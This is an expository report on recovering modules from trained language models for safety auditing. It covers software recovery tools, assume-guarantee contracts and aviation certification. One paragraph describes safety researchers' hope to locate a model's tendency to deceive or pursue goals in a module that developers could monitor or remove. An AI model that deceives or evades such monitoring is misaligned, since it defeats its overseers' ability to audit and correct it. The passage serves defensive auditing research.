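# Recovering modular architecture from trained models as a basis for auditing

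## Architecture recovery in software and in trained models

Architecture recovery means identifying a system's modules and how they connect by examining the system itself, when reliable design documents are missing. A module is a group of parts meant to do one job and to have few connections to the rest of the system. Software engineers have long recovered the architecture of programs whose documentation was lost or out of date. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained neural networks, now attempt something similar on models that never had a design document.

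With both software and trained models, an auditor faces a working system that people depend on, but has no trustworthy account of its parts. Tests from the outside cover only the inputs someone thought to try. If the system really divides into modules, the auditor can hope to check them one at a time and combine the results into a claim about the whole.

### Inherited software and its architecture

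*When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) defines a legacy system as a business-critical system that becomes harder to maintain as its technology ages, its documentation deteriorates and the organisation loses expertise. An older definition by Bennett, quoted in *A generic cloud migration process model* (2020), describes vital systems "that we don't know how to cope with". Such systems are common in government. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2025) reviewed 69 federal systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement or renewal. These 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven were running with known security vulnerabilities. Two Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

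The word "architecture" has a broad and a narrow sense. The standard definition, in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry *architecture, &lt;system&gt;*, is broad and covers a system's elements, their relationships and the principles behind its design. Lakhotia's *Architecture recovery techniques* uses the narrow sense, in which an architecture is a partition of the program into modules, each a set of functions, procedures, variables or type declarations. Most recovery tools compute a partition of this kind. A complete proposal for how a system divides into modules is called a decomposition.

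*Software Architecture Reconstruction* points out that a program's code explicitly marks its classes and packages but not its architecture, which drifts as the program evolves. In *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017) found that many projects have no architecture documents or only outdated ones. Van Deursen, Hofmeister and colleagues, in *Viewpoints in Software Architecture Reconstruction*, list auditing among the tasks that are hard to do without information about the architecture.

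Recovery usually starts with a tool that scans the code and builds a dependency graph. The nodes are parts of the system, typically source files, and the edges record which part uses which. If a function in Alpha.c calls a function in Beta.c, the graph gets an edge from Alpha.c to Beta.c. The tool then groups the nodes, keeping densely connected ones together where possible. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović et al., 2026) describes this bottom-up clustering as the most widely used automated approach, though recent work also uses language models to read the repository and describe its structure.

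The last step is to check the result, ideally against a ground-truth architecture, which is a division of the system that its own developers have certified. Certification takes a lot of work. Lutellier and colleagues needed two years of regular discussions with the Chromium browser's developers to obtain a ground-truth architecture for it. When they compared the results of automated tools with such references, they judged every technique's accuracy to be low.

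Even a certified division is only one of several defensible ones. Sas and colleagues write that code does not determine a unique architecture. Van Deursen and colleagues argue that no standard set of architectural views fits every purpose, so they begin a reconstruction by deciding what problem it has to solve. An auditor worried about leaks of personal data, for example, needs a map of where data flows, which may not match the division that a maintenance team finds natural.

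### What a trained network consists of

A neural network computes its output using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons form layers, and later layers work on the output of earlier ones. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network scores well on some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

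Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. This list is the residual stream, the shared channel between layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that this addition creates implicit weights between parts that are many layers apart. This makes it awkward to draw a dependency graph, because almost every part could be connected to every part in later layers.

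Some individual neurons are easy to interpret. Olah describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that detects cars. Through its incoming weights, a window detector excites it when windows appear at the top, and a wheel detector excites it when wheels appear at the bottom. A property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a car, is called a feature. Many other neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Olah reports that toy networks built to study the effect fit five features into a two-dimensional space. If large models do the same, a single neuron can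 serve several functions, and any method that sorts neurons into separate groups will misplace some of them.

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a model does: they switch the part off, or replace its output with another value, and see what changes. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the example of an image classifier in which only one neuron detects dogs. Without that neuron, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs. They also warn that the effect of disturbing a neuron can depend on which others are disturbed with it, and that some neurons are redundant, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the part does nothing.

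A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, so researchers need a way to compare two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token $x$ the probability $P(x)$ and the ablated model gives it $Q(x)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and an ablation changes both to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37.

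### Why researchers look for modules in networks

Engineers can build modules into a network by giving it separate branches or by training several networks and joining them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) surveys such designs. Recovery deals with emergent modularity, where a network that starts out uniform develops distinct groups of parts during training.

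Much of the hope of finding modules in trained models comes from biology. Brains have regions that specialise in language, vision or memory, and Amer and Maul list possible reasons evolution favoured this, including the cost of long-range wiring and environments whose changing goals share subgoals. Training imposes no wiring cost unless someone adds one, so the analogy proves little by itself. Vision models supply more direct evidence. Olah reports that when designers gave such a model separate branches, one branch learned colour detectors, another curve detectors and a third detectors of three-dimensional shape. Models without branches had a similar division in the strengths of their connections. The pattern fades in later layers, and researchers did not see it in language models. Olah guesses that superposition hides it there.

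Safety researchers have their own reason to look for modules in trained models. If a model's tendency to deceive, or its pursuit of goals, were concentrated in one module, a developer could monitor that module, or set its weights to zero and then retrain briefly to restore useful skills lost with it. Finding such a module is a more modest aim than reading a model's particular thoughts, and neuroscientists located many functions in the brain long before they could explain how any of them worked. But the plan is speculative, because it requires that groups of tightly connected neurons correspond to the kinds of behaviour people worry about, and that retraining does not recreate the unwanted module.

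Modules might also make thorough inspection feasible. Olah would most like to establish that a model will never deliberately do some particular harmful thing in any situation it could face. Models are enormous and only small parts of them are understood, so Olah proposes exploiting modularity as one way to close the gap. Still, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives priority to identifying features. A program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables is much harder. On this view, modularity makes a model easier to understand once its features are known, but it cannot substitute for knowing them.

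Early attempts to partition trained networks had "very limited success" in finding partitions made up of many parts, according to a survey by Räuker and colleagues. The methods fell into two families. Some researchers clustered neurons by the weights between them, without running the network, and others clustered neurons by how their activity relates to inputs or outputs. Räuker and colleagues suggested combining these methods with training that encourages modularity from the start.

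The evidence has improved since 2022. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else.

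This is good evidence of specialisation, but it is far from a decomposition. The researchers chose the tasks, the sets include only a small part of the network, and an auditor cannot infer from low overlap how strongly two sets are connected. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) gets closer to a full grouping. It sorts neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into modules, and the user sets how many. With ten modules, one large module covers algorithmic programming, and with twenty it splits into narrower ones, such as code analysis and debugging. The labels come from language-model summaries of text that strongly activates each module, so they are a poor guide to what the same neurons do on other text.

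### The two procedures side by side

Olah's 2022 note compares a network to a compiled program whose source code is gone. The weights correspond to the program's binary file of machine instructions, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable. The table extends the comparison to recovery. The word "architecture" can mislead here, because in machine learning it usually means the layout of layers that a model's designers chose, which is public for many models. In the comparison, that layout corresponds to the processor a program runs on, so the modules still have to be found.

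| | Inherited software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Part to be grouped | Source file, class or function | Neuron, attention head or feature |
| Dependency between parts | Call or other use of a named symbol | Weight, or causal influence measured by intervention |
| Clues to a part's purpose | Names and comments | Inputs that activate it, effects of ablating it |
| Grouping already present | Folders, packages, build files | Layers and heads, which fix the order of computation but not the jobs |
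| Enforcement of boundaries | Compiler and language rules, in part | None |
| Design document | Missing or out of date | Never existed for the learned parts |
| Reference for the check | Division certified by developers | No counterpart; behavioural tests stand in |

The dependencies in the second row can be defined in more than one way. Lutellier and colleagues distinguish a file that only declares that it includes another from one that uses something in it, and found that recovery generally works better with dependencies based on use. A weight is like the declaration because it shows that one neuron can affect another, while an intervention shows whether it does so on a given set of inputs.

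Trained networks lack the folders and identifiers, such as function names, that help reveal a program's architecture. Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *What Carries Architectural Signal?*, assigned the files of ten software systems to modules, with a few files from each module already labelled. A simple rule based on a file's folder reached a median accuracy of 89 to 100%, depending on the system. This task is easier than recovery because the list of modules was known, but the result suggests that developers record much of a program's architecture in its folders. Networks do have dependencies, and in the same study, file descriptions that encoded dependencies did better on most systems than descriptions built from words alone. This gives network researchers some reason to hope that connections are informative by themselves.

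Trained models also have no designer who can confirm a proposed division into modules. Software goes from a design to source code to a binary, whereas training, as Olah points out, turns an objective directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. The engineers who trained a model can explain its layers and its data, but they didn't decide which neurons would do what. Researchers instead test a proposed division with ablations and measures such as KL divergence. Räuker and colleagues caution that an interpretation holds only for the kind of data on which researchers have tested it.

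Trained models have no compiler to enforce boundaries between modules, and this difference from software may matter most for safety. A Java compiler rejects a direct call from one class to another class's private method, so an auditor who finds such a boundary can rely on it to some extent. Nothing in a transformer prevents one group of neurons from reacting to what another group writes into the residual stream. A boundary between them is a regularity in the weights or the data, and it may not hold on an unusual input.

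A network auditor sometimes has a more complete record of the system than a software engineer does, because some software dependencies appear only while a program runs. Olah points out that, unlike neuroscientists, researchers studying neural networks can see every weight, record every activation without damaging anything, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

How much these differences matter depends on what the auditor wants from the modules. Software reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes an expert who looks for shortcuts, makes educated guesses and closely examines only the part that matters for the task, such as the code that checks a serial number. An incomplete and partly wrong map is good enough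 for that. A safety argument, by contrast, would need something like an assume-guarantee contract for each module, which guarantees something about the module's output whenever its inputs meet stated conditions. The auditor would also have to show that nothing outside the listed modules and connections could break that guarantee. Anyone planning an audit around modules recovered from a trained network needs to know whether they can support such an argument or only help people understand the model.

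## What a component-wise safety argument needs

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from computer science, combines separate checks of modules into a claim about the whole system. Aviation researchers have extended it to systems whose parts can fail. The method relies on properties that engineers normally build into a system from the start, so anyone who recovers a decomposition from a finished system has to show that the decomposition has those properties.

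### Contracts and the rule for combining them

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines an assume-guarantee contract as a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a component assumes about its inputs and $G$ is what it must deliver on its outputs whenever $A$ holds. A component meets the contract if its behaviour satisfies $A \Rightarrow G$, so the contract does not constrain the component when $A$ is false.

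Suppose two components with contracts $(A, G)$ and $(A', G')$ run together. Their combined guarantee is

$$(G \lor \neg A) \land (G' \lor \neg A'),$$

which means that each component keeps its own contract. Their combined assumption is

$$(A \land A') \lor (A \land \neg G) \lor (A' \land \neg G').$$

The first term covers cases where both assumptions hold. The other two cover cases where a component gets acceptable inputs but violates its guarantee, which cannot happen if both components have passed their local checks. If $G$ implies $A'$, the first component supplies everything the second needs, so the user of the combined system only has to ensure $A$.

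An auditor also needs the notion of refinement. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. The last step of a component-wise argument is to show that the combined contract refines the safety claim about the whole system.

Choosing the right assumptions can be harder than applying the formula. Narter and colleagues work through an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor turns the distance to an obstacle and two alerts into speed commands. An earlier version of the scenario assumed that each alert would keep clearing, but the two alerts could still alternate forever, and the car would never move. They therefore assume that there will always be another moment when both alerts are clear.

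A component-wise argument can also fail when each component's guarantee relies on the other's. Rushby (2001) warns in *Modular Certification* that such reasoning is circular and can be unsound. Suppose one program will send a message if a second program does, and the second will send one if the first does. Both keep their contracts if neither sends anything, so we can't conclude that a message will arrive. One solution is to argue step by step in time, so that each guarantee depends only on what the other component did earlier. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and an argument about modules that each span several layers could follow that order.

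### A proof from local checks, and how it fails

An infusion pump might have two software components. A limiter reads the requested dose $r$ and outputs a permitted dose $d$, the smaller of $r$ and 10. A driver reads $d$ and sets the flow to $f = kd$, where $k$ is a constant in memory with the value 2.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter | $0 \le r \le 100$ | $0 \le d \le 10$ |
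| Driver | $0 \le d \le 10$ | $0 \le f \le 20$ |

Each contract is easy to check without looking at the other component. The limiter's guarantee is the driver's assumption, so the flow never exceeds 20 for any request between 0 and 100. The variable $d$ drops out, so the system's contract involves only $r$ and $f$.

Suppose the limiter has an undeclared connection to the driver. For requests above 90, the limiter stores a temporary value, 5, in the memory location where the driver keeps $k$. A request of 95 then gives $d = 10$ and $f = 50$. The limiter still meets its contract because $d$ is within bounds. The driver still passes when tested alone because $k$ stays at 2. Both local results are correct, but the claim about the system is false. Tests of the whole pump would also miss the problem unless they included a request above 90.

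Formal methods can exclude this kind of overlap by definition. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) verify protocols that keep distributed databases consistent. Their proofs use inductive invariants, which are statements that hold at the start, remain true after every step and imply the desired safety property. In a toy protocol, several databases must agree whether to commit or abort a transaction. Dardik and Kang put the databases' states in one component and the coordinator's records in another, then give each component a contract and prove it with a local invariant. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole protocol, so no two databases can disagree. With some manual work, the method also verified an industrial protocol used at MongoDB that existing automatic tools could not. But Dardik and Kang define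 composition only for components that share no state variables and interact solely through named joint actions, such as "prepare" and "commit". The parts of a transformer do not meet this condition because they share the residual stream.

### What the rule takes for granted

The pump's flow limit follows from two contracts only because no other code drives the motor. *Explicit Assumptions*, by Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, notes that developers almost never formally verify all of a program's code, so the argument may depend on unchecked assumptions about the remainder. In a decomposed network, the corresponding gap is the residue, the part of the computation that the modules don't explain. The safety claim can still hold if the residue's effect has a known limit. For example, if the patient can tolerate a flow of 25 and the unexplained code can add at most 3 to the proven limit of 20, the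 flow is still safe.

The limit has to cover the worst case. Suppose removing the residue changes a language model's predictions by a KL divergence of 5 on one input in 100,000 and has no effect on the others. The average divergence is only 0.00005, but the rare input may be the one that causes harm.

The list of connections also has to be complete. Failures in systems built from components are generally due to unintended or incorrect interactions, according to Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* (2011). In the slides *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby distinguishes interfaces that engineers overlook from ones they never intended. Engineers may overlook, for instance, that two programs influence each other through the machine they both control, which a diagram of the software would not show. Unintended interfaces arise from shared resources or from faults. Language models have a counterpart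 to the overlooked interface because a model takes the text it has generated as input. One module can therefore affect another by changing a word of the output, even if no internal connection links them directly.

A module's specification must be precise enough that a check could show it to be false, for example "$d$ is between 0 and 10". A topic label for a group of neurons, such as "code debugging", is too vague because nobody can use it to derive what the next module will receive.

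A complete list of the connections in normal operation does not show what happens after a fault. For example, the pump's limiter might overwrite $k$ only when it crashes. Freedom from interference is the stronger property that a fault or change in one component can disturb another only through declared connections.

All of this has to hold for every input that the safety claim covers, but tests only sample those inputs. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in a thousand, and it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. If each of fifty modules fails on one input in a thousand, at least one module could fail on as many as 5% of inputs. Ablation tests of module boundaries also only sample inputs, which is one reason some researchers try to prove properties of parts of networks for whole ranges of inputs.

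### How safety engineers build the conditions in

Regulators certify an aircraft as a whole, and Rushby uses Concorde to explain why. In normal operation, Concorde's tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through mechanical load and heat, and engineers can derive requirements for the tyres from those effects. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No description of the normal interfaces includes that connection, and a different aircraft might not have it. Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form. A narrower version may be feasible for software components that share computers on a given aircraft.

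Aircraft traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer, and this physical separation kept most faults from spreading. Newer designs save money by running several functions on shared computers, so the platform has to provide the separation. It does this through partitioning, which protects each component's memory, computing time and communication even when another component has failed. The mechanism must lie outside the components because a failed component may not stay within its limits. A faulty component can then harm others only by sending bad data or performing its own function incorrectly, and contracts can cover both. In the slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby calls the result composability, meaning that a component keeps its properties when engineers put it into a larger system.

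Partitioned systems still need a plan for failure. Ordinary verification shows that components work together correctly, but certifiers also want to know that a failure won't have serious consequences. Rushby therefore gives each component a normal guarantee and one or more weaker, abnormal guarantees. For example, a thrust reverser may normally use data from the engine controller, but it must detect when the data stop or become corrupt and then respond safely.

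Rushby ranks these guarantees in levels, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for more serious failures. If a component's internal faults are at level $i$ and its neighbours deliver guarantees of level $i$ or better, it must also deliver level $i$ or better. Otherwise one component's failure could weaken a neighbour's guarantee, which could further weaken the first component's guarantee, and so on. For a network, this would mean specifying what each module does when it receives a wrong or strange activation from another.

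ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a comparable requirement called freedom from interference, which means the absence of failures that cascade from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. If developers cannot show this for software components that differ in criticality but share a controller, they have to develop all of them to the standard required for the most critical one.

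Certifiers want more than evidence that interference is rare. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) names a lack of partitioning as one cause of corrupted data and timing problems. For the two most critical classes of software, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends considering runtime protections, because probabilistic approaches or static analyses alone may not be adequate. Researchers who study boundaries in trained networks mostly rely on these two kinds of evidence, measuring the effects of interventions on a sample of inputs or analysing the weights. A developer could in principle enforce a recovered boundary by blocking every undeclared connection across it, but that would change the model, which would then have to be tested again.

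### Components approved for reuse

Suppliers would like to have a component approved once and sell it for many aircraft. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular that is still active, offers a limited way to do this for items such as operating systems and software libraries. The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after certifying a product or authorising equipment that uses it, and acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

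The approach resembles a contract in which the supplier states, for each objective in the software standard, whether it claims full, partial or no credit and on what assumptions. The company that integrates the component into a new system must confirm those assumptions and gets no credit where they fail. It must also do the work that a supplier typically cannot finish alone, including analyses of timing, memory use and coupling, whose results depend on the surrounding software and hardware.

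A reusable component often contains code that the new product does not need, and the FAA wants the companies involved to consider how to keep that code from running by accident. The agency also asks how much verification they must repeat when the compiler or processor changes. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights directly, so an earlier result about a module would need at least as much scrutiny before anyone reused it.

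### Designs reconstructed from finished code

A recovered decomposition is a design description written after the system exists. Aviation has long dealt with such documents. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for airborne software, allows developers to use reverse engineering to regenerate missing or inadequate documents. After several companies proposed to do this, an international group of regulators, the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), set out its concerns in a 2003 position paper, CAST-18.

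CAST-18 was never binding and is not in force. According to FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the team's papers were "neither policy nor guidance documents", the team has been inactive since October 2016, and the agency has removed the links to the papers. Reverse engineering is still legitimate. Rierson, in *Reverse Engineering*, cites a definition of it from DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C and refers developers who need to upgrade older software to a stricter level to its section 12.1.4. In DO-178B, the section with that number permits reverse engineering.

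The concerns in CAST-18 remain relevant to anyone who reconstructs a design. Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) discuss them in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study that is not FAA policy. Developers may have no access to people who know what the software was meant to do. They may be unable to trace the aircraft's requirements down to the code, which makes unwanted functions hard to recognise. The code may also lack safety functions that the aircraft needs, and a description derived from the code will not show that they are missing.

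The most serious concern with recovered modules is that the reconstructed requirements may follow the code too closely. If a requirement merely restates the code, tests based on it check only what the code does, not whether that behaviour is right. Romanski and colleagues would not allow this practice. They give the example of debugging code that a programmer forgot to remove. An engineer working backwards from the code may write a requirement for it, which makes the leftover code look intentional. An auditor who specifies a network module by observing what it does can make the same mistake, and a dangerous behaviour would then count as correct.

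Romanski and colleagues rely on subject matter experts, who know what the system should do, to judge whether the reconstructed requirements are sufficient, necessary and correct. No such expert exists for a trained model's modules, but the auditor can start from what the whole model must never do and work out what each module has to guarantee. For formal contracts, Narter and colleagues do this with an operation called the quotient, which computes the contract a missing component must meet from a target for the whole system and the contract of an existing component.

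Certifiers approve most reverse-engineered software. Romanski and colleagues received 162 responses to their software survey and found only one such project that had failed to gain approval. Even so, 18% of the certifiers said they reject any project that uses reverse engineering. Developers reported that authorities had asked for extra interpretations, constraints or data on 38% of projects. Romanski and Daniels worked for Verocel, a company that does reverse engineering for clients, so they had an interest in a favourable conclusion.

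Verocel's own records cover 13 approved projects with about 250,000 effective lines of code, in which its engineers logged 2,064 problems in the two most serious categories. They found 54% of these while manually deriving requirements and other descriptions from more detailed material such as code, and 23% through tests and coverage analysis. Reconstructing a design can therefore be a thorough inspection in itself, if the people doing it can read the material. Source code is far easier to read than a network's weights.

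### Checklist of conditions

To combine results about individual modules into a safety claim about the whole system, an auditor has to show that the decomposition meets five conditions.

1. Coverage: every computation that can affect the claim belongs to a module or to the residue, and there is a worst-case bound on what the residue can do to the output.
2. Complete interfaces: the declared connections include every route by which one module can affect another, including shared channels and the model's own output.
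3. Checkable specifications: each module has a contract $(A, G)$ that a check could show to be false. The guarantees come from what the whole system must do, cover faulty inputs from other modules, and together imply the safety claim.
4. Freedom from interference: a fault or change in one module cannot disturb another except through declared connections, either because a mechanism outside the modules prevents it or because the auditor has proved it.
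5. Validity beyond the test set: conditions 1 to 4 hold on every input that the safety claim covers, including inputs that nobody has tested and inputs that an attacker chooses.

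## How recovery tools group source code into modules

The person running a recovery tool chooses how to extract the dependency graph and how to group its nodes, and different choices can produce different modules from the same program. An auditor therefore needs to know which choices produced the recovered architecture.

### Extracting the dependency graph

In C and C++, the easiest dependencies to collect are include dependencies, which are declared in the source code, but a graph built from them can contain false edges and miss real ones. If foo.c includes the header bar.h, a file that declares functions and variables, but uses none of them, the graph shows a dependency that doesn't exist. If A.c calls a function in B.c, it normally includes only the header B.h, so the graph has no edge from A.c to B.c. In the Unix shell Bash, Lutellier and colleagues found 4 include dependencies between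 non-header files, compared with 1,035 actual dependencies.

Lutellier and colleagues extracted symbol dependencies, which reflect actual use, by compiling each C or C++ project into an intermediate form, finding every use of a function or variable and grouping the uses by file. They then added information from the include lines, because many headers only declare symbols and would otherwise drop out of the graph. The Chromium browser has about 298,000 symbol dependencies and 1.18 million include dependencies. A manual check of 343 randomly chosen symbol dependencies found no errors, but the researchers did not measure how many real dependencies their extractor missed. Missed dependencies matter more to an auditor who needs a complete list of connections.

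The user also decides whether to add transitive dependencies. If A uses B and B uses C, the transitive graph also has an edge from A to C. This can help group related files, but the graph quickly becomes too dense to process. For ITK, an image-processing toolkit, the number of dependencies rose from 30,784 to more than 19 million, and none of the recovery tools could handle it. Users with very large systems can instead use whole build modules as nodes, which reduces Chromium's graph to 4,455 edges. The tool then cannot split a build module whose files do unrelated jobs.

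Some calls have a target known only at run time. For example, a drawing program may call a shape's draw function, and the code that runs depends on whether the shape is a circle or a square. Class hierarchy analysis adds a dependency on every subclass that the call might reach. Interface-only resolution records only the general type named in the code, and a third option is to ignore such calls. The choice matters most in programs like ITK, where these calls account for more than 75% of the extracted dependencies, compared with 11% in Chromium. Class hierarchy analysis is the safer starting point for an audit because it errs towards including too many dependencies.

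Extractors miss other run-time connections entirely. A C program can call a function through a pointer (a variable that holds the function's address), but the extractor used by Lutellier and colleagues cannot follow such calls. Their Java extractor does not cover reflection, in which a running program selects a class or method by name.

### ACDC and an example worked by hand

Vassilios Tzerpos developed ACDC, the Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering, to produce modules with meaningful names and a manageable size. (ACDC here means the software tool, not the method of the same name for finding circuits in neural networks.) ACDC's main rule is to find dominators. A file dominates a group of other files if every chain of dependencies that enters the group passes through that file.

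York University's *ACDC Algorithm* describes a procedure that amounts to six steps:

1. Group the contents of each source file, and pair files such as B.c and B.h.
2. List the files by how many others they use, starting with the fewest.
3. Set aside files with more than 20 users as candidates for a support library, and files that use more than 20 others as "dispatchers".
4. Go through the list. When a file dominates others, put them together in a subsystem. Then arrange the subsystems in a tree.
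5. Repeat the search for dominators with the files from step 3 included, and group those that remain as support files or dispatchers.
6. Assign each leftover file to the subsystem that depends on it most.

Suppose the infusion pump from the previous section has seven source files. The operating system starts dose.c and alarm.c separately, so no other file uses them. York University considers ACDC unsuitable for systems with fewer than 100 source files, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

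| File | Uses | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| log.c | none | limiter.c, driver.c, buzzer.c |
| screen.c | none | alarm.c |
| limiter.c | log.c | dose.c |
| driver.c | log.c | dose.c |
| buzzer.c | log.c | alarm.c |
| dose.c | limiter.c, driver.c | none |
| alarm.c | buzzer.c, screen.c | none |

The table lists the files in ACDC's order, and none exceeds the limit of 20. The first two use no other files, so they cannot dominate anything. The next three use only log.c, but none dominates it because log.c can also be reached through the other two. Next, dose.c dominates limiter.c and driver.c, and alarm.c dominates buzzer.c and screen.c. The remaining file, log.c, joins the dose subsystem because two files there use it and only one in the alarm subsystem does. The result is one module with dose.c, limiter.c, driver.c and log.c, and another with alarm.c, buzzer.c and screen.c.

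Small changes can alter this result. With a limit of 2 instead of 20, log.c would go into the support library. If a programmer added logging calls to alarm.c and screen.c, log.c would move to the alarm module, although its own code and purpose had not changed.

A missing edge is more serious. Suppose alarm.c can stop the motor by calling driver.c through a function pointer. If the graph included this call, dose.c would no longer dominate driver.c. Each subsystem would then have one file that uses driver.c, and the rule in step 6 would not determine which one driver.c belongs to. If the extractor misses the call, ACDC returns the same division as before, which does not show that the alarm module can affect the motor.

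The division also puts the limiter and the driver in one module, although each had its own contract in the pump's safety argument. An auditor would have to split the module or write one contract for all four files.

### Grouping by score, similarity or topic

Bunch, the tool that Mitchell and Mancoridis describe in *On the automatic modularization of software systems using the bunch tool*, searches for the division of source code into modules that scores highest on a measure such as TurboMQ, which rewards dependencies inside modules and penalises those between them. Its hill-climbing versions start from some division, make a small change such as moving one file, and keep the change if the score rises. One version accepts the first improvement it finds, while another compares all the possible small changes and takes the best. The search ends when no small change raises the score.

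For the pump, the result of a search depends on its starting point. ACDC's division has a TurboMQ score of 1.69, and moving any single file lowers it, so a search that began there would stop at once. But a division into three modules scores 1.74: dose.c with limiter.c; driver.c with buzzer.c and log.c; and alarm.c with screen.c. Swapping limiter.c and driver.c gives the same score, so TurboMQ provides no basis for choosing which of them belongs with dose.c.

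Users of Bunch choose the search method and the number of runs. Because results can vary between runs, Lutellier and colleagues ran Bunch and ACDC five times on each input and reported averages. An auditor could instead compare the runs file by file and treat a file's placement as unsettled if its module changes.

The Weighted Combined Algorithm (WCA) builds modules from the bottom up. Each file begins as its own cluster with a list of features, such as the files it uses. WCA merges the two most similar clusters, recalculates the features of the merged cluster and repeats until it reaches the number of clusters the user set. In the pump, limiter.c, driver.c and buzzer.c have identical features because each uses only log.c. WCA would therefore group them early, even though they don't use each other and buzzer.c serves the alarm.

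*Scalable Clustering of Categorical Data and Applications* (Andritsos, 2004) introduced LIMBO, another bottom-up method. It chooses the merges that lose the least information about the files' features. For example, merging two files with identical features loses nothing. To handle large systems, LIMBO summarises the files in a tree, merges the leaves of the tree, and then assigns each original file to a cluster.

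The user of such a method also chooses the features. *Information-theoretic software clustering* (2005) notes that file names and ownership have proved useful alongside structural information, and criticises algorithms that treat all features as equally important. A method that uses ownership may put files in one module only because the same team owns them, and an auditor would learn little from that grouping about how faults spread.

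Architecture Recovery using Concerns (ARC) groups files by what their text is about. Garcia, Popescu and Mattmann, in *Enhancing architectural recovery using concerns*, define a concern as a system's "role, responsibility, concept, or purpose". ARC treats each file as a document of identifiers and comments. It uses a statistical model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to find topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and to estimate how much of each topic a file contains. ARC then merges files with similar topics. With too few topics, different jobs may be combined, while too many can split one job because programmers used different words for it. Copied or outdated comments can also cause ARC to group files wrongly, since it does not use the dependency graph.

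WCA, LIMBO and ARC return as many modules as the user requests, whether or not the program divides that way. Lutellier and colleagues could try numbers near the one in the developers' certified division, such as 40 to 80 for ArchStudio, whose certified division has 57 modules. An auditor without a certified division should instead try a wide range of numbers to see which boundaries persist.

### Combining dependencies, text and folders

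The trio module in the XML library Libxml2 shows how tools that rely on one kind of evidence can fail. It has eight files, and 14 of their 17 file dependencies are internal. Of the 1,857 occurrences of the word "trio" in the library, 1,811 are in this module. ARC nevertheless split the module into three clusters and added a Windows configuration file to one of them, probably because that file contains more of the remaining 46 occurrences than any other file. Bunch merged the module with 31 other files.

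*Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to motivate SARIF, a tool that combines dependencies, text and folders. SARIF first weights each dependency by its type and by the importance of the code at both ends. It treats a function as important if many other functions can be reached from it. This favours a module's interface over a small utility, such as a text-comparison function, that almost every module calls.

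An automated search on 100 popular projects per programming language set the weights for dependency types. An import received a weight of 8.3 and a plain call 0.18. The search favoured weights that produced highly modular clusters, without checking those clusters against developers' own divisions. The weights may therefore make a program look more modular than its developers would consider it.

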